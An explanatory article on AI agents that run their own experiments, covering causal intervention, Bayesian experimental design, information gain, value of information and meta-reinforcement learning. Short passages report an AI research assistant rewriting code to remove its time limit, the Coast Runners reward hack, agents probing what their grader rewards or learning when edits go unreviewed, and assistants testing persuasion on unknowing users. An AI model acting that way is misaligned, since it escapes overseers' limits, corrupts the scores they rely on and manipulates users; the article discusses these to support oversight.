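# AI agents that run their own experiments, and how to oversee them

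## What it means for an AI agent to run an experiment

An AI agent is a computer program that perceives its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal, with little human direction between steps. Some agents run experiments, meaning that they take actions at least partly to learn from the results, as scientists do. An agent may feed an amino acid to a yeast culture, change one line of a program and time the run, or send two wordings of a message to two groups of customers, and then use the results to decide what to do next.

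People who deploy such agents have to decide which experiments to allow, and on what or whom. They also need a way to check afterwards what the agent did and what it learned. Much of the difficulty comes from experimentation itself rather than from computers, because running an experiment always means doing something to the thing under study.

### Agents, policies and rewards

*We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent by its ability to perceive an environment and act on it, autonomously and toward a goal. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an assistant for a better phone contract. The assistant fetches a list of contracts from a price-comparison site, picks one, authorises the switch and cancels the old contract. Each step is an action. What the agent receives in return, such as the list of contracts or an error message,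 is an observation.

An agent's policy is the rule for choosing its next action based on everything it has seen and done so far. A policy π assigns a probability π(a | h) to each possible action a, given the history h of actions and observations. The policy is usually a neural network, and developers often train it by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a grader (a program, a model or a person) gives the attempt a numerical score, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the network so that actions leading to high reward become more likely.

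A language-model agent is an agent whose policy is a language model, which by itself only produces text. A surrounding program scans the text for commands, carries them out with a tool (a web browser, a code interpreter, a laboratory robot) and adds the output to what the model reads next. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example of ChemCrow, a language model with 18 chemistry tools, which planned and carried out selected syntheses within a workflow designed by experts.

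Such an agent learns on two timescales. Reinforcement learning changes the network itself over many tasks. An experiment run during a task normally leaves the network unchanged, but its result becomes part of the history h, which can change the agent's next action.

### Observing and intervening

Hospital records show that patients in intensive care die more often than other patients. Doctors send the sickest patients there, and those patients are the most likely to die anywhere. This is an example of confounding, because a third factor, severity of illness, affects both whether patients go to intensive care and whether they die, creating a correlation that doesn't measure the effect of intensive care itself. *Causal Direction from Convergence Time* (2026) points out that a model trained on such records can predict deaths very well and still not help determine whether sending more patients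 to intensive care would raise or lower mortality.

To answer that, somebody has to intervene, which means setting a variable to a chosen value and watching what follows. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes intervening from observing. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of an outcome Y among cases where X happened to have the value x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when somebody sets X to x.

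The two can point in opposite directions. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, work through a clinic with two treatments, A and B, for a chronic disease. Physicians give A to the oldest fifth of their patients and B to everyone else. The oldest fifth never recover, whichever treatment they get. A would cure the youngest 40 percent of all patients, and B somewhat fewer; suppose it would cure the youngest 30 percent. An agent that sees treatments and outcomes, but not ages, then faces these figures:

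| Treatment | Recovery among patients whose physicians chose it | Recovery if every patient got it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 40% |
| B | 37.5% | 30% |

Of every 100 patients, 80 get B and 30 of those 80 recover, which gives the 37.5 percent. B looks far better from the records alone, but it is the worse treatment.

More records would not help, since a million patients would yield the same misleading column. Even adding each patient's age would not settle the matter in this clinic, because no younger patient has ever received A. Somebody has to give A to a younger patient and see what happens. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) recounts a general result, a 2022 theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all causal systems, observational data do not determine the effects of interventions. An investigator can sometimes work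 out an effect from observational data, but only by already knowing enough about which factors influence which.

An experiment does not require a human investigator. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, older philosophical theories of causation gave human action a central role, whereas newer ones require only a suitable cause from outside the system, human or not. A software agent can be such a cause, but acting is not sufficient. The physicians in the clinic also acted, but the agent could learn nothing reliable from their treatment choices because those choices depended on the patients' ages. An agent that tries its new method on the easy cases first will be misled in the same way. The usual remedy is random assignment, in which a coin flip decides who gets which treatment, so the decision does not depend on the patient's age.

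### Exploring and exploiting

An agent that can intervene must still decide when learning is worth the effort. Suppose it has tried one setting of a machine ten times and got six good parts, and has tried a second setting once and got a bad part. It can exploit, which means acting on what it knows and staying with the first setting, or explore, which means trying the second again to learn more about it, even though the first looks better. If the second setting in fact makes good parts nine times in ten, its first part still had a one in ten chance of being bad, and an agent that only exploits would never discover that it had stayed with the worse setting.

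The standard model of this choice is the multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines. As Park and Lee describe it, the agent repeatedly picks one action, sees its reward, and weighs gathering information against taking the action that looks promising. How much it should explore depends on how many choices remain. Learning about the second setting is useless if only one part is left to make, but if ten thousand are left, the possible gain far outweighs the loss from a few dozen trial parts. Statisticians can also calculate how much a given trial is expected to teach, which they call its expected information gain.

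In reinforcement learning, a policy often explores by picking actions partly at random, and training reinforces whatever happened to score well. An agent that designs experiments explores more deliberately. It has several hypotheses, or rival explanations, and looks for an action whose result would depend on which one is true. Park and Lee show how an agent can also use its knowledge of which variables cause changes in others to rule out many interventions before trying any, while keeping at least one of the best.

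### What every experiment changes

Go back to the clinic, and suppose an agent proposes to settle the question with 200 new patients, half on A and half on B by coin flip. About 40 of the first hundred will recover and about 30 of the second. Had all 200 received A, 80 would have recovered instead of 70, so the knowledge costs ten recoveries, and nobody could have avoided the cost by choosing better, since which treatment was better is exactly what nobody knew. (The clinic's existing practice, though, cures only 60 in 200. Refusing the experiment has its price too.)

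Overseeing experiments is a problem because every experiment changes something as well as yielding information. In Park and Lee's formal account, an intervention replaces part of the mechanism under study with a fixed value, so the agent is temporarily working with a modified system. The change may be trivial, such as the line left in a server's log when an agent fetches a price list, but a dose of medicine cannot be undone. Some designers of automated laboratories use this difference to decide what an agent may do alone. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and Katzenburg (2026) let an agent select measurements but require authorisation for operations that alter the state of the laboratory.

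An agent that edits a file, observes the result and then restores the file leaves the computer as it was but keeps what it learned. Learning something is usually the purpose of the experiment, but it is less welcome if the agent learns that nobody reviews edits made at night.

Whether an action is an experiment depends on why the agent took it, and an observer cannot tell the reason from the action alone. For example, an agent might word e-mails to two customers differently to suit each reader, or to see which wording works. A rough test is whether the agent would have acted differently if it had known it would never see the result.

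### The environment, people and the grader

Formally, an agent's environment is everything outside it that it can affect. For oversight, it helps to treat people and graders separately and use "environment" only for the machines, materials, files and software around the agent.

Experiments on the environment may cause damage that outlasts the test, including damage to the limits people have placed on the agent. Gabriel and colleagues describe an AI research assistant that tried to remove a strict time limit by rewriting the code. This was a shortcut more than an experiment, but an agent that is free to alter its surroundings in order to learn could make the same change.

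An agent that experiments on people may harm or manipulate someone who never agreed to take part. Gabriel and colleagues observe that assistants affect their users by influencing which information and opportunities reach them. If an assistant presents the same purchase in two ways and notes which one the user accepts, it learns something about how to influence that user, who may never find out about the trial.

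Experiments on the grader are troubling because an agent that finds out what its grader rewards can raise its score without doing better work, and overseers often rely on that score to judge everything else. In a well-known case, an agent trained on the boat-racing game Coast Runners earned more points by repeatedly crashing into objects that carried points than by finishing the race, so it kept crashing. It learned to do this through trial and error alone during training. A more capable agent could form a hypothesis about its grader and test it on purpose.

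The categories overlap, of course. A customer who rates a chatbot's answers is a person and a grader at once, and both worries apply.

### Experiments that agents chose in 2026

Agents already choose experiments in ordinary software work. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set a coding agent to improve the training of a small language model and left it running for two days. According to VentureBeat, the agent reads the training code, forms a hypothesis about what might help, edits the code and trains the model for a fixed time, typically five minutes. If the model's prediction error falls, the agent keeps the edit; otherwise it reverts the edit and tries something else. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together sped up the training of a larger model by 11 percent.

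That is one success in 35 tries, a rate most laboratories could not sustain. It was tolerable here because a failed run left only a computing bill and a note of what had not worked. The set-up also limited the agent to one file it could modify, one measure to improve and a fixed time for each run, so it was experimenting on only a small part of its environment.

Some AI agents run experiments in physical laboratories, where mistakes take longer to fix. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes a visit to the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots mix, bake and X-ray powders through the night in search of better materials. An AI agent interprets each result and proposes the next round. If a rack jams, a graduate student gets an alert and can try to fix it remotely. People still decide what to investigate, and the lab completes its cycles about 100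 times as fast as a human researcher. But speed is not enough. *Nature* later corrected the lab's best-known paper, from 2023, after outside researchers questioned whether the dozens of materials it reported as new really were.

The A-Lab is an example of closed-loop experimentation, which *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) defines as experimentation where earlier observations determine each new measurement. A system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden runs closed-loop experiments on baker's yeast. Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*. Software first mined existing data for associations, such as that yeast strains with less of the amino acid arginine resist caffeine better. Language-model agents then designed experiments to test these associations. For this one, the test was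 to add arginine and caffeine to yeast cultures and compare their growth with that of cultures given a different amino acid as a control. Arginine increased the caffeine's toxicity more than the control did.

Most of the associations fared worse. The yeast responded in the predicted direction for three of the nine hypotheses. Nine is a small number, and some of the misses can be explained by the fact that adding a nutrient to the broth did not always raise its level inside the cells, which was the variable the experiment was meant to change. Still, the results illustrate how much a pattern in existing data can differ from what happens when somebody acts on it. One of the three successes came out of the loop itself. The system analysed the results of an earlier test, picked out a compound called aminoadipate, and found in a new experiment that it partly protects yeast against formic acid.

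A control can also stop an agent from accepting a false positive. In October 2026 Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* presented agents that design molecules and test them on laboratory robots. Zhang (2026) describes one of their searches, for molecules that bind the protein myoglobin, in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, a report for a Chinese science newspaper. The system appeared to have found better candidates, but a control showed that they did not really recognise the target. The system then changed its design rules, and the next round went better.

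None of these agents works alone. As of July 2026, Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues knew of no verified case in which an agent had made a new discovery and confirmed it by experiment from end to end (*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, 2026). The Chalmers system comes close, though people prepared its solutions, carried some plates between machines and reviewed each proposed experiment for safety. It is now limited partly by how few hypotheses it can test. The data mining produced 1,933 hypotheses, and the robots tested a handful because each test takes materials and time. Brunnsåker and colleagues expect that a larger version will have to select strictly for the hypotheses that yield the most information per run.

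## Working out what an experiment is worth

An agent that can run only a few of its possible experiments has to judge in advance which ones would teach it the most. Optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics, turns this judgement into a calculation. Much of it goes back to *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), in which Dennis Lindley proposed scoring an experiment by how much uncertainty it should remove on average. Lindley took his measure of uncertainty from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, and intended the score for experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to guide a decision.

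Chaloner and Verdinelli (1995), in *Bayesian Experimental Design*, later fitted this measure and its alternatives into a single theory of decisions, but they knew of almost no case in which anyone had used the theory to plan a real experiment. By the time Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) reviewed the field in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, the theory had been used successfully in psychology, physics and neuroscience, but its use was still modest. The main obstacle had been the amount of computation it required.

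### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Suppose an agent has to find out why a web service has become slow. It has two hypotheses, that the database is at fault or that the network is, and considers them equally probable. These starting probabilities are its prior, written p(θ), where θ is the true cause.

The agent can restart the live database or read a log. For each experiment d, it needs the likelihood p(y | θ, d), which is the probability of each possible result y under each hypothesis θ. Suppose that after a restart the service speeds up with probability 0.9 if the database is at fault and 0.1 if the network is (traffic might happen to drop at that moment). The log contains a particular warning with probability 0.6 if the database is at fault and 0.4 if the network is.

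Once the agent has seen a result, it updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule:

p(θ | y, d) = p(θ) × p(y | θ, d) / p(y | d)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis given the result. The denominator is the overall probability of the result, averaged over the hypotheses. If the service speeds up after a restart, the numerator is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for a database fault and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for a network fault. The denominator is their sum, 0.50, so the posterior probability of a database fault is 0.45/0.50, or 90 percent. A warning in the log would raise that probability only from 50 to 60 percent.

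### Expected information gain

Shannon's measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the possibilities. Even odds between two hypotheses give an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty gives 0. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) The expected information gain of an experiment is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it:

EIG(d) = H[p(θ)] − average over y of H[p(θ | y, d)]

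The first term is the agent's present uncertainty about the cause. The second is the uncertainty it expects to have left, averaged over the possible results and weighted by their probabilities, because the agent cannot know beforehand which result it will get. Whichever result the agent gets, the restart leaves odds of 90 to 10, with an entropy of 0.469 bits, while reading the log leaves odds of 60 to 40, which is hardly better than a coin flip.

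| | Restart the live database | Read a log |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the result if the database is at fault | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Probability of the result if the network is at fault | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Entropy left afterwards | 0.469 bits | 0.971 bits |
| Expected information gain | 0.531 bits | 0.029 bits |
| Downtime | 10 minutes | none |

The same quantity has a second form, in which results and hypotheses trade places:

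EIG(d) = H[p(y | d)] − average over θ of H[p(y | θ, d)]

The first term is how unpredictable the result is, and the second is how unpredictable it would remain if the agent already knew the true cause. For the restart, the difference is again 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

The second form shows that a result can be uncertain without being informative. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game of 20 Questions in which a language model has to identify a famous person. Whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal is very hard to predict (0.89 bits of uncertainty), and knowing who the person is barely helps (0.88 bits), so asking gains 0.01 bits. Whether the person is European is about as hard to predict (0.97 bits) but easy to answer once the name is known (0.17 bits), so asking gains 0.80 bits.

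Statisticians call the quantity Lindley's measure. *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) notes that it is never negative and is zero only if the result is independent of what the agent wants to know. A single result can still leave the agent less certain than before. Suppose the agent starts out 90 percent sure that the database is at fault, restarts it, and sees no improvement. The odds are now even, and the entropy has risen from 0.469 bits to 1 bit. Averaged over both possible results, the restart still gives this agent 0.211 bits of information, less than half of what it gives an agent that starts with no opinion.

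Ebrahimi and colleagues show that each further observation of the same kind adds no more information than the one before, provided that the observations are independent once the cause is fixed. The agent would therefore need at least 19 independent log readings to learn as much as it would from one restart, and rereading the same log would not produce independent readings.

### Charging for the downtime

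The restart easily provides the most information, but it takes the service down for ten minutes, which the formula doesn't account for. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, observes that statisticians also usually set costs aside and treat choosing an experiment as maximising information.

One remedy is to subtract a penalty for downtime. If the penalty is λ bits per minute, the restart is worth 0.531 − 10λ bits and reading the log is worth 0.029. The restart is still the better choice at 0.04 bits per minute, where it is worth 0.131, but at 0.06 it is worth −0.069 and the agent should read the log. The two options are equal at about 0.05 bits per minute. Cheng and Huan (2025), in *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design*, use a reward of this form: information gained minus a penalty for each experiment.

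The arithmetic is simple, but few people could say whether a minute of downtime is worth 0.04 bits or 0.06. Other methods avoid setting this exchange rate by dividing an experiment's gain by the resources it uses. *Cost-Aware Bayesian Optimization for Prototyping Interactive Devices* (2026) does this to try less demanding changes, such as adjusting a parameter, before more demanding ones, such as rebuilding a device. *Designing Informative Actions* (2026) uses the same division to score experiments that research agents propose, and gives a score of zero to any experiment that exceeds its budget. In one of its examples, six interventions with nine repetitions each use 7.75 units of a budget of 8. If a proposal is open to several readings, each is tested against the budget separately, so a reading that exceeds the budget is detected even if another fits.

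Reading the log causes no downtime, so dividing its 0.029 by downtime gives an infinite score. *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning* (2026), which studies designs with hazardous regions and a fixed total budget, includes a factor of one plus the cost. With downtime in minutes, dividing by that factor gives the restart 0.531/11 = 0.048, which beats the log's 0.029. If the agent counts downtime in seconds instead, the restart scores 0.531/601, or less than 0.001, and the log wins. The choice of unit therefore determines how heavily downtime counts, even if nobody chose that weight deliberately. Dividing also never gives a negative score, so it can rank experiments but cannot show that none of them is worth running.

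Sometimes an experiment leaves the people in it worse off, as it did in the clinic. For such cases, Chaloner and Verdinelli describe a score that adds the expected total outcome to the expected information, each with a weight that the experimenter has to choose because it can't be calculated. If the new treatment looks sufficiently worse than the existing one at the outset, the best design under this score gives nobody the new treatment. How much worse it has to look depends on the weights.

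### Information that would change a decision

The price per bit becomes unnecessary if the agent asks what the information is for. As Chaloner and Verdinelli recount, Lindley himself set out this approach in 1972, building on earlier work by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer. The experimenter makes a decision in two parts, first choosing an experiment and then, with the result in hand, choosing what to do. The experiment's value of information is the improvement it brings in the second part:

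VoI(d) = average over y of [best expected utility given y] − best expected utility now

Utility is whatever the decision-maker wants more of. In the slow service, suppose the team must repair either the database or the network, and the wrong repair means 60 more minutes of slow service. For simplicity, assume a slow minute is as bad as a minute of downtime. With even odds, a repair chosen now would be wrong half the time and add 30 slow minutes on average. If the team restarted the database first, the repair would be wrong one time in ten, adding 6 minutes on average, so the restart is worth 24 minutes, or 14 after subtracting its 10 minutes of downtime. If the team read the log first, the repair would be wrong 40 percent of the time, adding 24 minutes on average, so the log is worth 6. The team should therefore restart the database, unless the wrong repair would add less than about 33 slow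 minutes, in which case it should read the log.

In these figures, a bit from the restart is worth about 45 minutes and a bit from the log about 200 minutes, so any single value per bit would be wrong for at least one of them.

The value of information can also be zero when the information gain is positive. If the team is moving the service to a new data centre tonight whatever the cause, the restart still gains 0.531 bits, but it is worth nothing to the team and takes ten minutes. Less obviously, suppose the agent starts out 70 percent sure that the database is at fault. A log without the warning would lower that to 61 percent, and the best choice would still be to repair the database. Reading the log gains 0.024 bits, but neither result would change the decision. In *Action-BED*, Rossa, Phillips and Rainforth (2026) object more generally that entropy treats all information alike, although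 some of it is useless for the task. When an agent wants to run a slow or expensive test, an overseer can ask which decision the result could change.

One defence of information gain comes from Lindley (1977), who argued in *The Distinction Between Inference and Decision* that every decision that depends on a given unknown quantity requires the same posterior, so a statistician can calculate it without knowing what anyone will decide. This is a good reason to analyse data without a particular decision in mind, but a weaker reason to choose experiments that way. An agent with time for only one test has to leave something uncertain, and what it can safely leave uncertain depends on the decision ahead. An agent doing open-ended research may have no particular decision ahead, and in that case it can reasonably choose experiments by information gain instead.

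In *Changes in Utility as Information*, DeGroot thought the line between the two approaches was less sharp than it looks. Rossa and colleagues support this view by proving that maximising expected information gain is the same as maximising the value of information for one particular decision. In that decision, the agent reports a probability for every hypothesis, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one. Other measures of uncertainty correspond to other decisions. Variance, which an auditor can also use to check an agent's choices afterwards, corresponds to estimating a number with a penalty equal to the squared error. An agent that maximises bits therefore chooses experiments as if its job were to report accurate probabilities, although in the slow service its job is to pick a repair.

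### One step at a time, or a whole sequence

The traditional procedure for running a series of experiments, as Rainforth and colleagues describe it, is to calculate the expected gain of every available experiment, run the one with the highest, update the probabilities and repeat. This usually works better than fixing all the experiments in advance, because each choice can draw on the results so far. But the procedure is greedy, meaning that it ignores how each choice affects what the agent can learn later.

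Suppose the agent can't do a restart but can switch on detailed tracing, which reveals nothing by itself. Reading a trace would then distinguish the two causes as well as a restart does. Switching on tracing gains 0 bits and reading the ordinary log gains 0.029, so a greedy agent reads the log. At the next step it faces the same comparison and reads another log. After two steps it has gained less than 0.06 bits, while an agent that planned both steps together would have switched on tracing, read the trace and gained 0.531.

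A greedy agent that chooses experiments by the value of information instead of bits can make a similar mistake. Suppose the earlier agent, which is 70 percent sure the database is the cause, has three logs from separate machines. Reading only one or two of them cannot change its decision. But if all three lack the warning, the network becomes the more probable cause, at 59 percent. Reading all three avoids an average of 1.2 minutes of slow service. A greedy agent looks only one step ahead, so it values each log at zero and never opens the first.

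A planner therefore maximises the total gain over the whole sequence, which Rainforth and colleagues show is the sum of the gains expected at each step. This is difficult because there are so many possible histories to consider. With ten experiments to choose from and two possible results for each, looking five steps ahead gives 20⁵, or 3.2 million. Researchers increasingly train a policy in advance to make these choices, so the agent does not have to search during the experiment.

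Planning should also include when to stop. Cheng and Huan prove that, for a given way of choosing experiments, it is best to stop when the reward for stopping is at least the expected reward for continuing. If we subtract 0.03 bits for each minute an experiment takes, the first restart is worth 0.531 − 0.3 = 0.231 bits. A second, after the first has left odds of 90 to 10, would be worth 0.211 − 0.3 = −0.089 bits, so the agent should not restart again. Many experimenters instead stop when some statistic crosses a fixed threshold. Cheng and Huan illustrate the problem with three simulated runs that used the same threshold. One stopped after a single experiment and missed larger rewards, another never reached the threshold and continued past its best point, and the third stopped near its best point only by luck. They found that planning helped most where later experiments depended strongly on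 earlier ones.

### Why the calculation is expensive

With two hypotheses and two possible results, you can calculate an experiment's value by hand. For most real experiments the calculation has no exact solution, so a program has to estimate the value by simulation. It draws a hypothesis at random, simulates a result y, and compares how probable y was under that hypothesis with how probable it was overall. The overall probability p(y | d) is an average over all the hypotheses, so the program has to run a second set of simulations for every simulated result.

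Rainforth and colleagues report that in most problems, the mean squared error of the basic nested method shrinks no faster than C^(−2/3), where C is the total amount of computation. Making the typical error ten times smaller therefore takes 1,000 times the computation, compared with 100 times for an ordinary, unnested simulation. The program also has to repeat the estimate for every candidate experiment, and again after every result.

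Several methods reduce the computation needed. If an experiment has only a few possible results, as a yes-or-no question does, the program can go through them all instead of running the inner simulation, as Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) do in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*. In many other cases, newer estimation methods match the speed of ordinary simulation. Rossa and colleagues remove the nesting by training one network to choose experiments and another to make the final decision, which leaves only the average loss to estimate.

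For a language-model agent, each likelihood can require another call to a model. To compare 20 questions against 50 hypotheses, an agent needs 1,000 likelihoods before it asks anything. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, consider this prohibitive when an agent has to respond in real time. The calculation can still be worthwhile. In tests by Choudhury and colleagues on the game 20 Questions, language models that calculated the gain of each candidate question had a win rate averaging 37.4 percentage points higher than models that chose questions without the calculation.

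### When the true explanation is not on the list

All of these figures depend on probabilities that a person or a model supplied. Suppose the agent is working at night, when traffic often falls, so the service would speed up after a restart half the time even with a network fault. The agent still uses its daytime figure of 0.1. It expects 0.531 bits from the restart, but the correct figure is 0.147. If the service speeds up, the agent becomes 90 percent sure that the database is at fault, when it should be only 64 percent sure. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) treats wrong assumptions about noise and failure to allow for stray data points as the two main ways a model can be wrong. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) warns that a wrong model can lead an experimenter to choose designs that only look informative.

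An overconfident prior can also lead to a bad design. Chaloner and Verdinelli show that if experimenters claim precise knowledge of how an existing treatment performs, the optimal design may include no control group. They concede that some would not call this an experiment, and that it is safe only if the prior holds for the subjects being studied. Language models' priors don't warrant that much trust. Choudhury and colleagues found that they were typically overconfident about a small number of hypotheses, and even a strong model of the time often proposed hypotheses that earlier answers had ruled out.

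The worst case is that the agent's model leaves out the true explanation altogether. Statisticians call such a model misspecified. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) defines a misspecified model as one that cannot reproduce the true behaviour at any setting of its parameters. If the real cause of the slow service is a faulty software release, for example, restarting the database does nothing. After one failed restart, an agent that applies Bayes' rule correctly is 90 percent sure that the network is at fault, and after a second it is almost 99 percent sure. It calculates that a third restart would gain only 0.03 bits of information, so it has little reason to look further.

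A wrong model can also distort which data the agent collects. Rainforth and colleagues point out that if an experimenter assumes a straight-line relationship, the most informative tests are always at the two extremes. An agent that assumes a straight line while testing doses of fertiliser will use only the lowest and the highest. If the crop grows best at a dose in between, the agent will never test that dose and can't detect the mistake from its data.

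Adding "something else" to the list of hypotheses does not solve the problem, because nobody can say how probable a log entry is under an unspecified explanation. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* instead treats the choice of experiment as a game against an opponent who can distort the model by a limited amount, and looks for the experiment that does best in the worst case. This protects against probabilities that are somewhat off, as the night-time figure was, but it helps less when the right hypothesis is missing from the list.

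In *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026), the agent tests its best explanation against the data and, if the fit is poor, asks a language model to propose new ones. After 15 experiments in a benchmark of chemical reactions, the method recovered a standard law of enzyme reactions almost exactly. For a reaction with a less familiar law, it settled on the wrong kind of formula and missed the benchmark's accuracy threshold, which a rival method met.

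Such a check detects a missing explanation only if the data look odd under the explanations already on the list. The faulty release would go undetected, because a network fault would make both restarts fail 81 percent of the time. The agent would probably discover its mistake only after somebody had repaired the network and the service was still slow.

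## Training an agent to choose experiments

Training a policy in advance means an agent doesn't have to calculate the value of every experiment as it goes. Some researchers reward the policy for succeeding at tasks where experiments help, and others reward it for the information it gathers. Researchers first tried both approaches with small networks and artificial problems, and have since applied them to language models.

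### Learning across tasks and within one

Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an agent better at the task it practises. In meta-reinforcement learning, the agent practises a whole family of tasks that differ in the very details it needs to find out, so it gets better at finding them out. Researchers call this family a task distribution, because each practice task comes from it at random. Training repeats four steps:

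1. The trainer draws a task, such as a slow web service with a fault in either the database or the network, and does not reveal which.
2. The agent acts for a number of steps, which make up an episode. At each step the network takes in the newest observation and its own last action and reward, and it keeps a memory of earlier ones.
3. The training procedure adjusts the network's weights, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.
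4. The trainer clears the memory and draws another task.

In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) call adjusting the weights across tasks the outer loop. The inner loop runs within a single episode, where the weights stay fixed and only the memory changes. If a restart speeds up the service, the agent's memory records this and the agent can repair the database next. After training, the researchers freeze the weights, so the agent learns only through the inner loop.

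An agent can learn to experiment at the start of an episode even if it is rewarded only at the end. Suppose each fault occurs in half of the tasks, the agent may run one test before choosing a repair, and a correct repair earns 1 point. With the same probabilities as before, an agent that repairs without testing averages 0.5 points, one that reads the log first averages 0.6, and one that restarts the database first averages 0.9. The restart itself earns no points, but training credits each action with the reward that comes after it. Episodes that begin with a restart tend to end in a correct repair, so the agent restarts more and more often.

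This training fails if the tasks are too alike. If the database is at fault in 95 percent of them, it is still the more likely cause (68 percent) after a failed restart. No test result would change the choice of repair, so the agent has no reason to learn to test.

The agent also has to learn two things at once. A restart helps only if the agent chooses its repair according to the result, and it can learn to do that only if it sometimes restarts. At first it picks repairs at random and scores 0.5 with or without the restart. In a problem this small, it will try the right combination often enough to start learning, but in a larger one it might never do so.

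### Five variables and four interventions

Dasgupta and colleagues believed they were the first to show directly that causal reasoning can arise from this kind of training. In every episode, their agent faced a new system of five variables connected by cause and effect. Each of the ten possible links had a strength of −1, 0 or 1, so there were 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible systems. A variable's value was the sum of its causes' values, each multiplied by the strength of the link, plus a little noise. One variable was always hidden and could affect several others, as severity of illness did in the hospital records.

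Each episode had five steps. In each of the first four, the agent picked one of the four visible variables, the environment set it to 5, and the agent saw what happened to the others. In the fifth step, a quiz, the environment set a random visible variable to −5 and told the agent which one. The agent then picked a variable and received its value as the reward. For example, if setting B to 5 had made C fall to about −5, then setting B to −5 should raise C to about 5, so C would be a good pick.

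The agent neither gained nor lost points during its four interventions, except for a 10-point penalty if it tried to answer the quiz early. An agent that picked a variable at random in the quiz would score −1.25 points on average, and one that only avoided the variable at −5 would score about 0. To do better consistently, an agent had to know what caused what.

The researchers chose 12 systems at random and kept them out of training, along with every system that matched one of them after relabelling the variables, for a total of 408. The agents therefore could not have memorised an equivalent of any test system. The researchers trained eight copies of each agent and tested them with frozen weights on 1,632 episodes, one for every combination of a held-out system and a quiz variable.

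Agents that chose their own interventions scored significantly higher than agents that received random ones. The researchers also trained agents that could only observe, which picked a variable and saw a case where it happened to equal 5 without anyone setting it. Over all episodes, intervening was only marginally better than observing (p = 0.06), but it was clearly better (p = 0.00001) when the hidden variable confounded the quiz, where observation should in theory fall short. Chosen interventions also beat random ones in systems with six variables, of which there are about 14 million, and in systems where effects were not proportional to their causes.

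Random interventions are a weak baseline, though. In general, an agent has to intervene on each visible variable once to work out the whole system. Four random picks cover all four variables only 9 percent of the time, so an agent that had only learned to go through them in a fixed order would also outperform random picks. The comparison does not show that the agents used each result to choose the next test.

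These agents also had an action that meant "set this variable", which few real agents have. The agent in *Towards Intervention-Centric Causal Reasoning in Learning Agents* (Lansdell, 2020) had no such action and could only move up, down, left or right. It first watched an object bounce around a small grid with three buttons, one of which opened a door. It then had ten steps to get out, too few to try every button. It had to learn which of its movements amounted to pressing a button. After about 200,000 trials, it usually went to the correct button and then to the door.

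### The training tasks become the prior

Meta-reinforcement learning trains a network to maximise its average score over tasks drawn from a distribution. A Bayesian planner maximises the same average if its prior is that distribution. A perfectly trained network would therefore behave like the ideal planner, including in how much it explores, even if nobody had programmed Bayes' rule into it.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested this on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks, all simple enough to have a known best solution. In one bandit task, the agent had 20 pulls to divide between two slot machines whose chances of paying out changed each episode. The ideal player counts each machine's wins and losses, converts those counts into a score that includes the value of learning more, and pulls the machine with the higher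 score. The trained networks earned virtually the same as this player. Their memories also held much the same information as the ideal player's counts, since the researchers could translate the state of one into the state of the other and largely reproduce its choices.

So whoever designs the training tasks also sets the agent's prior, deliberately or not. If no training task contains a faulty software release, the agent in effect learns that such releases do not occur, and it will misread them much as the Bayesian agent did when its list of hypotheses was incomplete. The match with the ideal planner has also been established only for small problems. Nobody can calculate the ideal policy for an agent that repairs real web services, or check how close training has come to it.

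### When reward alone was not enough

*Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which agents did not learn to experiment from reward alone. An agent moved around a simulated room and earned points for choosing the odd one out among four objects. In each episode, only one property (colour, shape or texture) determined the right choice, and the agent could not see which property it was.

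In the first three trials, the agent had a "magic wand" that could change one property of one object. If it gave an object a unique colour, chose that object and scored, colour was the property that counted. Each of these trials was worth 1 point. The fourth, without the wand, was worth 10, so the agent could earn a higher total by using the early trials to experiment.

Agents trained only on reward could not learn the task, but those that also had to predict explanations learned it well. Each explanation was a short sentence saying, for instance, that the agent's choice was wrong because shape was what mattered. The simulator provided these explanations during training but not in the final tests.

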